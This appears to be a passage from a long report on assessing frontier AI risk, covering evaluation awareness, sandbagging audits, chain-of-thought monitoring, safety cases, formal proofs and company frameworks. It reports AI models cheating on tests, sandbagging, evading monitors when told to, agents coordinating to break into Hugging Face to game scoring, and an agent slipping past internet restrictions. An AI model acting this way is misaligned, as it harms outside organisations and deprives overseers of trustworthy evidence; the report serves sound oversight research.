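The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. If time horizons double every four months, that gap equals about a year and a half of progress. None of the three rules is clearly right, because a model that cheats on a task might or might not have been able to solve it honestly. Leaving those attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

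METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. This seems sensible, but the conclusion depends on evidence from outside the test, some of it supplied by Sol's developer.

Better instructions might reduce cheating, since METR believes that the wording of a task affects how often models cheat. More reasoning probably won't help, because *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models exploited faults slightly more often when they reasoned for longer, although the effect varied a lot between models.

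### Tests built from real conversations

One way to make a test harder to recognise is to replay real conversations with a new model, as OpenAI does. Williams and colleagues found that models showed far less awareness of being tested in these replays than in traditional tests, and about as much as in real use. The replays also correctly predicted whether misbehaviour would become more or less common in 12 of the 13 cases where its frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with 7 of 13 for a set of deliberately difficult prompts.

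Replayed conversations carry traces of the older model that took part in the original. Even after Li and colleagues replaced up to nine messages at the end of real conversations with new ones, models' judgements of whether a conversation was a test still depended on which company's model had produced the original. This is a bigger problem for outside assessors, who have to use whatever conversations are public, than for a company replaying conversations with its own earlier models.

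Outside assessors can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. OpenAI calls it a "loose but useful proxy" for its own data, even though the two datasets are two to three years apart. Predictions based on WildChat were least accurate where use has changed most, particularly for technical misbehaviour and AI agents, the areas that matter most for loss of control.

The main limitation is that a model rarely gets the chance to do something catastrophic in an ordinary conversation. OpenAI itself recommends traditional tests for risks that are rare but severe. Testers have to invent those situations, which makes them easier to recognise as tests. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* suggests that testers should focus on making the task plausible, because in the models it examined, awareness depended more on that than on how realistic the surrounding story was.

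### Looking for signs inside the model

A model's internal activity might reveal that it recognises a test even if it doesn't say so. Heidari and colleagues compared six models' activity on 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model it was talking to a real user, and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. The average difference gives a direction in the model's internal state. The researchers could then use this direction as a detector, called a probe, to measure how far any other prompt pushed the model in that direction.

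At the best layer, the probes distinguished benchmark questions from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model. But they barely predicted when a model would mention a test. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and for most models a random direction did about as well.

This could mean that models often recognise tests without saying so, or that the probes detect something else. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* supports the second explanation. It varied the format of prompts separately from their purpose and found that probes responded overwhelmingly to the structured format typical of benchmarks. Such a probe would flag an exam question that a student had pasted into a chatbot and miss a test written as casual chat.

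Counting signs of awareness in what models write is also difficult. Heidari and colleagues had an AI judge rate answers on a scale from 0 to 3 and told it to choose the lower category when in doubt. It found signs of awareness in about 3 to 6 per cent of answers from fully trained versions of the model Olmo. When they had the same answers rated on a scale from 0 to 100, the figure was between 57 and 67 per cent. Nobody can tell which scale is more accurate without knowing which answers really involved awareness, so rates published in different studies may not be comparable.

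*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained to leave a marker whenever it recognises a test without saying so. The markers give researchers known answers to check a probe against, prompt by prompt. A probe that passes would be more trustworthy, although a model trained to leave markers may represent tests differently from one that learned about them by itself.

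Altering a model's internal activity, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5, is useful even without a reliable detector. If the model behaves equally well when researchers make it act as though the conversation is real, that is modest evidence that it wasn't behaving well only because it thought it was being tested. Outside assessors need access to the model's internals to do this. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that they should have it, because tests that use only a model's answers are increasingly affected by the model's awareness of being tested.

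### Blind audits

Detection methods may look effective when their inventors know which models are sandbagging. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) removed this advantage in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged by doing badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag but had odd habits, such as using too many double negatives. A separate blue team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbagging models without knowing how many there were.

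The blue team caught one sandbagger, missed the other, and wrongly accused all three honest models. It had relied too much on reading transcripts and trying different prompts, and the odd habits misled it. Probes for deception did better and correctly flagged one of the sandbaggers, but the double negatives also triggered them.

The team then had another 80 person-hours in which it could also train the models. This time it got two of the five right, still worse than expected by chance. After training on a single correct example from the relevant test, both sandbaggers performed at their full ability. However, some honest models improved too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

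Testers who only want to measure a model's capabilities can train it briefly on each test and use the higher score, without needing to detect sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend this for now. The training worked only with examples from the same test, so testers need a correct answer for the model to learn from. For the most dangerous tasks, such an answer may be hard to get or unsafe to write down.

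These results come from one blue team and a handful of models, and Taylor and colleagues say they cannot offer statistical guarantees. For two successes out of five, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval is about 5 to 85 per cent. The red team also directly trained the models to sandbag, which may make the sandbagging harder to notice or easier to remove than sandbagging a model develops by itself.

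### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. People or other AI systems can monitor this text for signs that a model has recognised a test or plans to cheat. Several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called this monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*.

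OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that the check was less informative for GPT-6 Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely to write down incriminating information and better at controlling what its reasoning contains. According to the news site Forkast, Astra scored 60.9 per cent on this control, compared with 16.1 per cent for Sol. When OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, the model could underperform on tests undetected, and it sometimes evaded monitors during sabotage tasks.

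These findings show what Astra can do when instructed to, but not what it tends to do. OpenAI reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol overall, and that it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. But if the monitors rely partly on reading the model's reasoning, less informative reasoning would also reduce the number of flags. OpenAI acknowledges that it needs ways to audit alignment that don't depend on the chain of thought.

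Astra's design may be part of the cause, because some of its computation runs in internal loops that leave less text for people to read. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying and extending the technique until models' reasoning became completely opaque.

Companies can also damage this source of evidence through training. If a company penalises a model for writing about tests, the model may stop recognising them or only stop mentioning them. In a test where o3 could falsify a log, reasoning about grading and oversight fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent of samples after later training, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model now behaves well for good reasons or has learned not to write about bad ones.

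### When the test causes the harm

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing company. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to find out how the test was scored, so that they could game it.

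Anthropic had the same problem as OpenAI. The Anadolu Agency reported in July that three Anthropic models had breached three real organisations during tests that Anthropic had configured wrongly.

A test of a dangerous ability needs its own risk assessment. Suppose each agent in a test has a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching an outside system. If the agents act independently, a test with 1,200 of them has about an 11 per cent chance that at least one reaches an outside system. If they can communicate, one agent's discovery can help all the others, and the damage could be much greater.

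Testers can reduce this danger by isolating the test more strictly. After OpenAI decided that Astra might have a critical level of hacking ability, it kept many of its training and testing runs paused until it could move them to more secure environments. But an agent that can't reach anything real has another clue that it's in a test, which makes the results less informative. More realistic tests are riskier, because an agent that wrongly believes it is in a simulation may do something it would avoid if it knew the consequences were real.

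### Can anyone put a probability on misaligned behaviour?

For misbehaviour that a model doesn't hide, n clean tests put an upper limit of about 3/n on the rate. Recognition weakens this considerably. If a model recognises a share r of the tests and always behaves well in those, only the rest are informative, and the limit on its misbehaviour in conversations it takes to be real becomes

3 / (n × (1 − r))

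With 10,000 clean tests, the limit is 3 in 10,000 if the model recognises none of them, 3 in 1,000 if it recognises 90 per cent, and 3 in 100 if it recognises 99 per cent. If it recognises them all, the tests set no limit. Nobody knows r, the share of tests recognised, for a frontier model. The share in which a model mentions that it is being tested gives only a minimum for r, and r is probably highest for the invented emergencies in which misbehaviour would matter most.

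Testers can also measure how often a model misbehaves in one specific situation. For example, o3 misbehaved 10.8 per cent of the time when a high score would block its deployment. An analyst could put this rate in a risk model, but would still have to estimate how often such situations arise in real use and how often the behaviour leads to serious harm.

It is much harder to estimate the chance that a model has harmful goals and is hiding them. Suppose experts put it at 5 per cent before testing, and a harmless model would always pass the tests. If a model with harmful goals would pass 95 per cent of the time, a clean result lowers the estimate only to about 4.8 per cent. If it would pass just 10 per cent of the time, the estimate falls to about 0.5 per cent. Blind audits are the most direct way to measure how often such a model would pass, but they have involved far too few models to give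 a reliable figure. The initial 5 per cent would still be a matter of judgement.

Analysts can't be sure whether a better test result should lower their estimate of the risk. Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned alignment tests in 16 per cent of samples, compared with 43 per cent for a version of GPT-5.5, according to Forkast. Sol may recognise fewer tests, or it may mention fewer of those it recognises. METR found Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. If a future model showed far fewer such faults, METR could become more worried, since the model might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks a traditional test before release can't settle whether it has, because the assessor would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

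## Can a safety argument or a proof do without a probability?

Tests of a frontier model rarely settle whether it is safe, but a company still has to decide whether to train or release it. The company sets out its reasons in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Analysts start with a top claim and divide it into subclaims until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. They also look for defeaters, which are objections that would overturn a claim if true.

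A company could write all of this without giving a probability, which is part of the appeal when nobody has a reliable estimate of the chance of a catastrophe.

### From oil platforms to AI models

In 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. The public inquiry recommended that operators explain to the regulator why each platform was safe, and British regulations of 1992 made these explanations, called safety cases, compulsory offshore. Before then, operators mostly had to follow detailed rules, and nobody had to show that following them made a platform safe.

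Researchers began adapting the idea to frontier AI in earnest in 2024. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl and colleagues (2024) want developers to be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, which includes training and fine-tuning, as well as to deploy. This is a change from the oil industry, because an AI agent can attack other computers before its training is finished, whereas a platform can't hurt anyone while it is still being designed.

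An engineer can cite the failure rates of valves, but an AI developer depends largely on tests that the model may recognise. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument that a developer could make: that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it, that it would behave well despite being capable of harm, or that a trustworthy AI adviser vouches for it. The argument from inability is the simplest, but it stops working as models improve. For example, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, nobody could argue that they were incapable of a cyberattack.

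### A small safety case

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) gives a template for an inability argument about cyberattacks. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues start with risk models, derive test tasks from them, decide how to run the tests, and connect the results to the top claim. The example here follows the same pattern in a much simpler form.

Suppose a company wants to claim that its new model can't give a novice meaningful help with a cyberattack. That claim is too vague to check, so analysts first define its terms. They define a novice as someone with no training in computer security, and count help as meaningful if it raises the share of novices who complete an attack by more than five percentage points. They also limit the claim to the model on the company's own servers for the next six months.

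| Subclaim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The list of attacks covers what novices could attempt | Police records, catalogues of attack methods, interviews with specialists | An AI agent makes a new kind of attack possible |
| Anyone who could carry out a listed attack could also do the test tasks | Specialists compare the tasks with real attacks | The tasks are hacking puzzles, but the attack depends on deceiving people |
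| The model raises novices' success on the tasks by at most five points | A randomised trial with and without the model | The trial is too small to detect a larger rise |
| The testers brought out everything the model can do | Tests with the best available tools and after further training | The model underperformed on purpose |
| Nothing important will change in six months | Security checks and a rule that new tools require new tests | Someone steals the model or builds a better tool for it |

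The top claim needs all five. A company could run an excellent trial and still have a bad safety case, because the trial only measures how novices perform on selected tasks.

Even the trial would need many participants. If 10 per cent of novices succeed with or without the model, the company would need about 560 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of ruling out a rise of more than five percentage points at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The biology trial described earlier had 153 people in total, far too few to support such a subclaim.

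### OpenAI's safety cases for training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards its successes. The model may learn to cheat if cheating earns the reward, and because it acts while it learns, it can do damage before anyone decides to release it. OpenAI says the documentation would ideally be a full safety case, but it calls this an "aspirational north star" and doubts that AI safety cases can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

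Under the guidelines described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, developers should review the training data by hand and with AI agents, and adjust the graders to penalise cheating, so that training doesn't teach bad behaviour. They should also track how often the model recognises tests and set the rates at which they would block the run. Automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to disguise it.

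For containment, developers should use versions of the model from the training run to attack the sandbox (the isolated environment where the agents work) and every service the agents could access. For monitoring, they should keep records of the agents' actions that nobody can alter, and use a live system that alerts a person and pauses the training run before harm occurs.

These demands are sensible, but a list of safeguards is not a safety argument. The guidelines call for a monitor with high recall, which catches most misaligned actions. If agents take 1,000 such actions during a run, a monitor with 99 per cent recall misses ten. A safety case would have to explain why missing ten is acceptable, which depends on what the sandbox would allow those actions to do.

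OpenAI's guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model inside or outside the company, and OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify them. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz would treat any attempt by a model to do something forbidden as an incident, even if a safeguard stops it, and he does not find this in the guidelines. He also notes that the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would approve a run, and he would ideally give the board and technical staff a veto too. He thinks full compliance with the guidelines would be a great improvement but would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

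OpenAI had introduced safety cases by November 18, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model now has to pass one safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before public release.

### Twenty claims at 99 per cent

Suppose a safety case has 20 subclaims, the top claim depends on all of them, and analysts are 99 per cent confident in each. If the subclaims are independent, the chance that all are true is 0.99^20, or about 82 per cent. To be 99 per cent confident that all 20 are true, analysts would need about 99.95 per cent confidence in each.

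If the 99 per cent figure for each subclaim is right, the chance that all of them are true can only vary between 80 and 99 per cent, however the subclaims depend on each other. It is 80 per cent if no two errors can occur together and 99 per cent if all the errors would occur together.

Analysts can gain confidence by making more than one argument for the same claim. If either of two independent arguments would be enough, and analysts have 80 per cent confidence in each, the probability that at least one is sound is 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96. But if both arguments assume that testers brought out everything the model can do, and analysts are only 90 per cent sure of that, their confidence that at least one is sound can't exceed 90 per cent. In OpenAI's guidelines, good behaviour, containment and monitoring are partly separate reasons to expect no disaster, but a model that hid its intentions could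 weaken the evidence both that it behaves well and that monitoring works.

An 82 per cent confidence in the argument doesn't mean an 18 per cent chance of catastrophe, since a system can be harmless even if the argument for its safety is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, separate the two possibilities:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | argument sound) × P(argument sound) + P(catastrophe | argument flawed) × P(argument flawed)

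Suppose the yearly chance of catastrophe is 1 in a million if the argument is sound and 1 in 1,000 if it is flawed. With 82 per cent confidence in the argument, the total is about 1 in 5,500 per year, which is above the British nuclear limit of 1 in 10,000. Nearly all of that risk comes from the chance that the argument is flawed, so lowering the risk under a sound argument to 1 in a billion would hardly change the total.

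A safety case can leave out probabilities, but the decision to approve a system still depends on them. Someone who approves a system because it is "acceptably safe" has implicitly judged that the total risk is low enough.

### Attempts to measure confidence

The most obvious approach is to ask experts for the probability of each subclaim and combine their answers, perhaps in a Bayesian network. Dempster–Shafer theory instead separates doubt from ignorance. An assessor might assign 70 per cent to a claim being true and 10 per cent to its being false, and leave the other 20 per cent uncommitted for lack of evidence either way.

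Graydon and Holloway (2017) reviewed such methods in *An investigation of proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments*. They found little evidence that any would give trustworthy results in practice, and showed that the methods can give implausible ones. Suppose a method averaged the confidence in 20 subclaims. If 19 were at 99 per cent and one at zero, the result would be 94 per cent, even though the top claim depends on all 20 being true.

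Experience with frontier AI is similar. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Stephen Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify confidence in an inability argument about cyber misuse. They found that this was difficult but could improve the safety case. For now, that seems the best reason to quantify confidence. An expert who has to choose between 90 and 99 per cent must think about what could be wrong, even if neither number deserves much trust.

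Anthropic researchers who have published sketches of possible safety cases say that a safety case should ideally conclude with a bound on the probability of catastrophe. They say a full case could easily run to hundreds of pages. Such a case would probably have far more than 20 subclaims.

### Arguing towards the wanted answer

The people who write a safety case usually want the system approved. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that work on the safety case had been fatally undermined by a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. A careful search for hazards could have revealed the danger, but the people involved treated the safety case largely as paperwork.

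Nancy Leveson, the engineer who developed STPA, therefore thinks that analysts should try to show that a system is unsafe. A company can build some of this into its process, as OpenAI does when it calls for dissents in the form of pre-mortems in its guidelines. But a dissenter who works for the company may have the same blind spots as their colleagues, and may suffer for being right.

The best reply to the charge of bias is that outsiders can challenge an explicit argument, just as they can dispute the individual numbers in a risk model. In the small safety case above, a critic could refute the top claim by finding one attack missing from the list.

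Apollo Research has begun to examine this kind of argument at OpenAI. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced work with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months to assess four claims, which Mowshowitz sets out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*: that training gave models no incentive to subvert their safeguards, that strong tests don't provoke them to do so, that they have not tried to during internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. These claims resemble the subclaims of a safety case. Transluce will see some of OpenAI's safety case documentation.

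How much such an attack proves depends on what the attackers can see. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for reasons including security and intellectual property, and will choose which staff the team can interview. Transluce can't publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired say these arrangements make it easy for the company to hide problems.

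Apollo Research negotiated the right to publish the conditions and limitations of its work, as its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains, so readers should at least learn which questions it couldn't answer. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

Outsiders also need enough time. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days at OpenAI and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. A safety case of several hundred pages could have the same faults if nobody has time to check its evidence.

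### Guarantees against events that must never happen

Some researchers want a guarantee against the worst events, not just an argument that the risk is low. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. They found that all five combine deterministic guarantees against unacceptable events with probabilities for everything else, and they argue that AI should do the same.

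Aviation has a deterministic rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure. The reactor described earlier, with two emergency pumps and one water tank, would break such a rule, because an empty tank alone disables the cooling. The design might pass a probabilistic assessment, but the deterministic rule would require a second tank. The rule's advantage is that nobody has to trust the estimate that the tank is empty only once in a million uses.

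Touzet and colleagues leave it to policymakers to decide which events deserve this treatment. Jackson and colleagues cite the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel mines as precedents for prohibiting some risks instead of managing them. A prohibition states what an AI system must never do, but an assessor still needs a way to tell whether a particular system will comply.

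A deterministic guarantee needs no probability within its analysis, but it holds only under stated assumptions, and someone still has to ask how likely those assumptions are to fail. The defences at Fukushima Daiichi were designed for a tsunami less than 6 metres high, and the wave that hit the plant was about 14 metres high. The engineers' calculations may have been correct for the smaller wave, but somebody still needed to know how likely a larger one was.

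OpenAI has adopted one such rule and now trains frontier models without live internet access, so it doesn't need to estimate what each agent would do online. But it still has to be sure that the agents are completely cut off. In September 2026, an agent got through a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot.

### What a proof would have to specify

The strongest deterministic guarantee would be a mathematical proof. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) say that this requires a world model that describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks that the system meets the specification in that world model. Even a proof may still involve a probability, because its result can be a bound on one.

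For the small safety case, the specification might be that the model never writes a program that helps a novice break into a network. To prove this, someone would have to define such programs mathematically. A program that tries common passwords could be an attack or an administrator's security check, depending on who owns the network. The proof would also need a description of what novices know and how they would use a partial answer. The specification "no message leaves this cluster of computers" is much easier to define, provided the description of the cluster includes every route a message could take.

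Researchers have proved useful things about simpler systems. In 2009, a team led by Gerwin Klein completed a proof that seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code, behaves as its specification requires. The proof took about 20 person-years and assumes that the hardware works correctly. A verified core like this could help contain an AI agent without anyone having to understand the agent.

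Proofs about neural networks cover much smaller systems than frontier AI. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) examined networks with 300 neurons for warning aircraft of possible collisions. It proved, among other things, that for a defined range of positions and speeds, the networks never advise that there is no conflict when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proved minimum levels of accuracy for tiny networks, similar to language models, at picking the largest of a few numbers, a task that is exactly defined in a way that "harmful" is not.

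Critics doubt that such proofs are possible for frontier systems. Touzet and colleagues themselves call for research into new, verifiable kinds of AI, because developers obtain the inner workings of today's models by fitting billions or trillions of numbers to data, which leaves no design to verify. Anthropic's researchers think it is probably infeasible to guarantee the real-world safety of an AI system mathematically. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that a proof concerns a description of the world, and that nobody can describe something like the human body precisely enough to prove that a new molecule is harmless.

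Specifying what counts as safe seems a more fundamental difficulty than the size of the models. Better AI systems might easily write long proofs, and a small program could check them, but it could not check whether the specification had left out a way to hurt people. Proofs therefore look most promising for the sandboxes, networks and access controls around a model, where engineers can say exactly what must not happen. They would protect much less against the small group in the rented laboratory, because that harm begins when a person reads the model's answer.

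### How risk models and safety cases can feed each other

Touzet and colleagues note that safety cases don't aim to cover every scenario or to estimate likelihood and severity, and argue that risk models should do this. In the small safety case, a risk model could justify the limit of five percentage points. Suppose a regulator accepts at most $10 million a year of extra harm from novices' cyberattacks, and the risk model estimates that each extra point of success adds $2 million. The largest acceptable rise is then five points. Without such a calculation, the company could define "meaningful" to suit its test results.

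The defeaters in a safety case can in turn improve the risk model. If a critic finds that an AI agent can carry out an attack without any skill from the novice, analysts have a new scenario to estimate. If a new tool makes the AI model more capable, the subclaim that nothing important has changed fails, and analysts know which numbers to revise.

A risk model can also include doubt about the safety argument itself. Suppose analysts expect $8 million a year of extra harm if the testers brought out everything the AI model can do, and $60 million if they didn't. The first figure is within the regulator's limit. But if the analysts are only 90 per cent sure that the testers brought out everything, the expected harm is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 60, or $13.2 million a year. That is over the limit, so the company should not get approval until it has better evidence or stronger safeguards.

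## What do AI companies do now, and what does the law ask of them?

AI companies follow frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies specifying which safeguards each dangerous capability triggers. A company defines a dangerous level of capability, tests whether its new model has reached it, adds safeguards to match, and then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The company usually does all of this itself, and it doesn't normally approve a model by comparing an estimate of expected harm with a regulator's limit.

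Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 and published much of its reasoning, so the release shows how these decisions work in practice.

### How Anthropic approved Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known type of weapon that could do catastrophic damage. The small group in the rented laboratory fits this description. A model reaches CB-2 if it could replace one of the few world-leading specialists that a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

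Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, based mainly on a comparison with the earlier Claude Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below CB-2. Much of the detailed evidence is therefore in the Mythos 5.1 system card, which Anthropic published three weeks earlier.

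| Test | Result for Mythos 5.1 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | 0.81 and 0.87 | Anthropic considers a score above 0.80 notable |
| Virology questions with images | 0.58 | Experts averaged 0.221 |
| Designing DNA that gets past suppliers' safety screening | Met every criterion for 1 of 10 pathogens | 10 of 10 by at least one method would be of "low concern" |
| Predicting which altered virus shells would work | Beat a specialised AI model | Anthropic considers this notable |
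| Biology experts' rating of the help they received | Median of 2 out of 4 | 4 means help like that of a world-leading expert |

Mythos 5.1 passed several of these marks, including the one for the virus-shell test, which is meant to be relevant to CB-2. Anthropic still placed it below CB-2 because experts who worked with the model found that it rarely produced new ideas, made over-optimistic plans and sometimes misrepresented published findings. Anthropic regards automated tests as necessary but not sufficient for this decision. That is reasonable, since a model can do well on short tasks and still fail at a long project, but it means the decision depends on the judgement of a company that wants to release the model.

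However, one exercise suggests that a model can make up for some missing expertise. Five biologists, two of them specialists in plant disease, each worked with an expert in using language models. They had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an imaginary engineered fungus. The graders couldn't reliably tell the specialists' plans from the others, and the best non-specialist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. But there were only five teams, the task was defensive, and the comparison was with ordinary specialists, not the world's leading ones.

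Anthropic's safeguards for CB-1 include filters that run during conversations, controls on who is exempt from them, rewards for people who report ways around them, and protection against theft of the model. Anthropic calls the catastrophic risk that remains from Mythos 5.1 in this category with these safeguards in place "low, but still not negligible". It gave Opus 5.5 the same expanded biological safeguards as its most capable public models, although it had judged Opus 5.5 to be below CB-2. This makes an error in that judgment less dangerous, but it also makes safety depend more on the safeguards. When tested as a coding and computer-use agent without the production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

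Judging each model by its predecessor saves a lot of work, but small changes can add up. If every new model were 10 per cent riskier than the one before, the risk would nearly double after seven releases. Anthropic took a similar step with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on LessWrong, Anthropic produced no new risk report for that model because it did not advance the capability frontier beyond Claude Mythos Preview. An assessor can reduce this problem by occasionally comparing the newest model with a fixed limit instead of with its predecessor.

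### How low is "low"?

Anthropic also rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning harm from a model acting on goals its developers didn't intend. It rates this risk "low" for Opus 5.5. The July 24 system card for Claude Opus 5 still used an earlier assessment of "very low". Anthropic changed the rating in August, after disclosing that its models had breached real organisations during cybersecurity tests.

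Anthropic changed its rating when the evidence changed, which is a good sign. But the system cards' summaries don't give a probability for either rating. To use invented numbers, the risk might have risen from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, or from 1 in 100 to 1 in 50. A regulator with a limit of 1 in 10,000 would need to know the actual probabilities.

The rating comes from an argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. One of the argument's eight main claims is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe, undiscovered misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere. Four lines of evidence support this claim: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of how Anthropic trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. Anthropic describes the misalignment as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" based on each line of evidence.

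Several fairly weak pieces of evidence can together justify a stronger conclusion. Suppose analysts start with even odds that a model has such misalignment, and then consider four pieces of evidence. Two would each lower the chance to 20 per cent on their own, and the other two to 35 per cent. If all four are independent, together they lower it to about 2 per cent. If they all depend on the same assumption, for example that a misaligned model would have revealed its misalignment by now, the chance might stay close to 20 per cent.

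Another claim is that catastrophic harm from this kind of misalignment is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. If that means a 60 per cent chance and "very unlikely" means 1 in 10, the chance that a model is misaligned and the safeguards would fail is 4 in 100. If "very unlikely" means 1 in 1,000, the chance is 4 in 10,000. Both readings fit the ordinary meaning of "very unlikely", and they differ a hundredfold. The risk of catastrophe would be lower in both cases, because such a model might not be able to cause one.

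Phrases such as "serious possibility" can mean very different odds to different people. A 1951 American intelligence estimate used that phrase to describe the chance of a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, who helped produce the estimate, later asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent. To reduce this ambiguity, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) publishes a scale on which "unlikely" means at most 33 per cent and "very unlikely" at most 10 per cent. Such a scale helps readers notice when they disagree, though it doesn't make the estimates more accurate.

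The critique of Opus 4.8 objects instead that Anthropic's reassurance sometimes went further than its evidence, without claiming that the model was unsafe. A verdict of "very low" risk depended partly on tests that the model might recognise as tests and on AI judges similar to the model itself. Expressing the verdict as a number wouldn't fix these weaknesses.

### Risk Reports and their reviewers

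Anthropic tried out this kind of document in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) concluded that the risk from misalignment in the company's deployed models was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and an independent review by METR.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy made Risk Reports a regular practice in February 2026. Unlike a system card, which covers one release, a Risk Report covers all of Anthropic's models and explains how their capabilities, the threats and the safeguards relate to one another. Anthropic plans to publish one every three to six months, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Semafor reported that the same revision dropped the company's pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Mowshowitz considers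 the new policy a plan rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it whenever it likes.

The 186-page August report includes some unwelcome facts. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters against biological weapons were not running on contractors' conversations with Anthropic's models from May 2025 to April 2026. Contractors are less worrying than anonymous members of the public because the company knows who they are. But Anthropic published its February report during those months, and any risk estimate that assumed the filters covered every conversation was wrong. An analyst who has measured how well a filter works can still overestimate the protection if nobody has checked where the filter is switched on.

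Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of the reports, changed his mind after reading this one because Anthropic disclosed a lot that it didn't have to, though he adds the condition that the company isn't silently leaving out the worst. Readers can't check this. The rules also change between reports, and the August report lists new versions of the thresholds for automated AI research and for novel weapons. A company can have good reasons to reword a threshold, but it could also do so to avoid crossing it. It could remove most of the suspicion by publishing its verdict under both the old and new wording.

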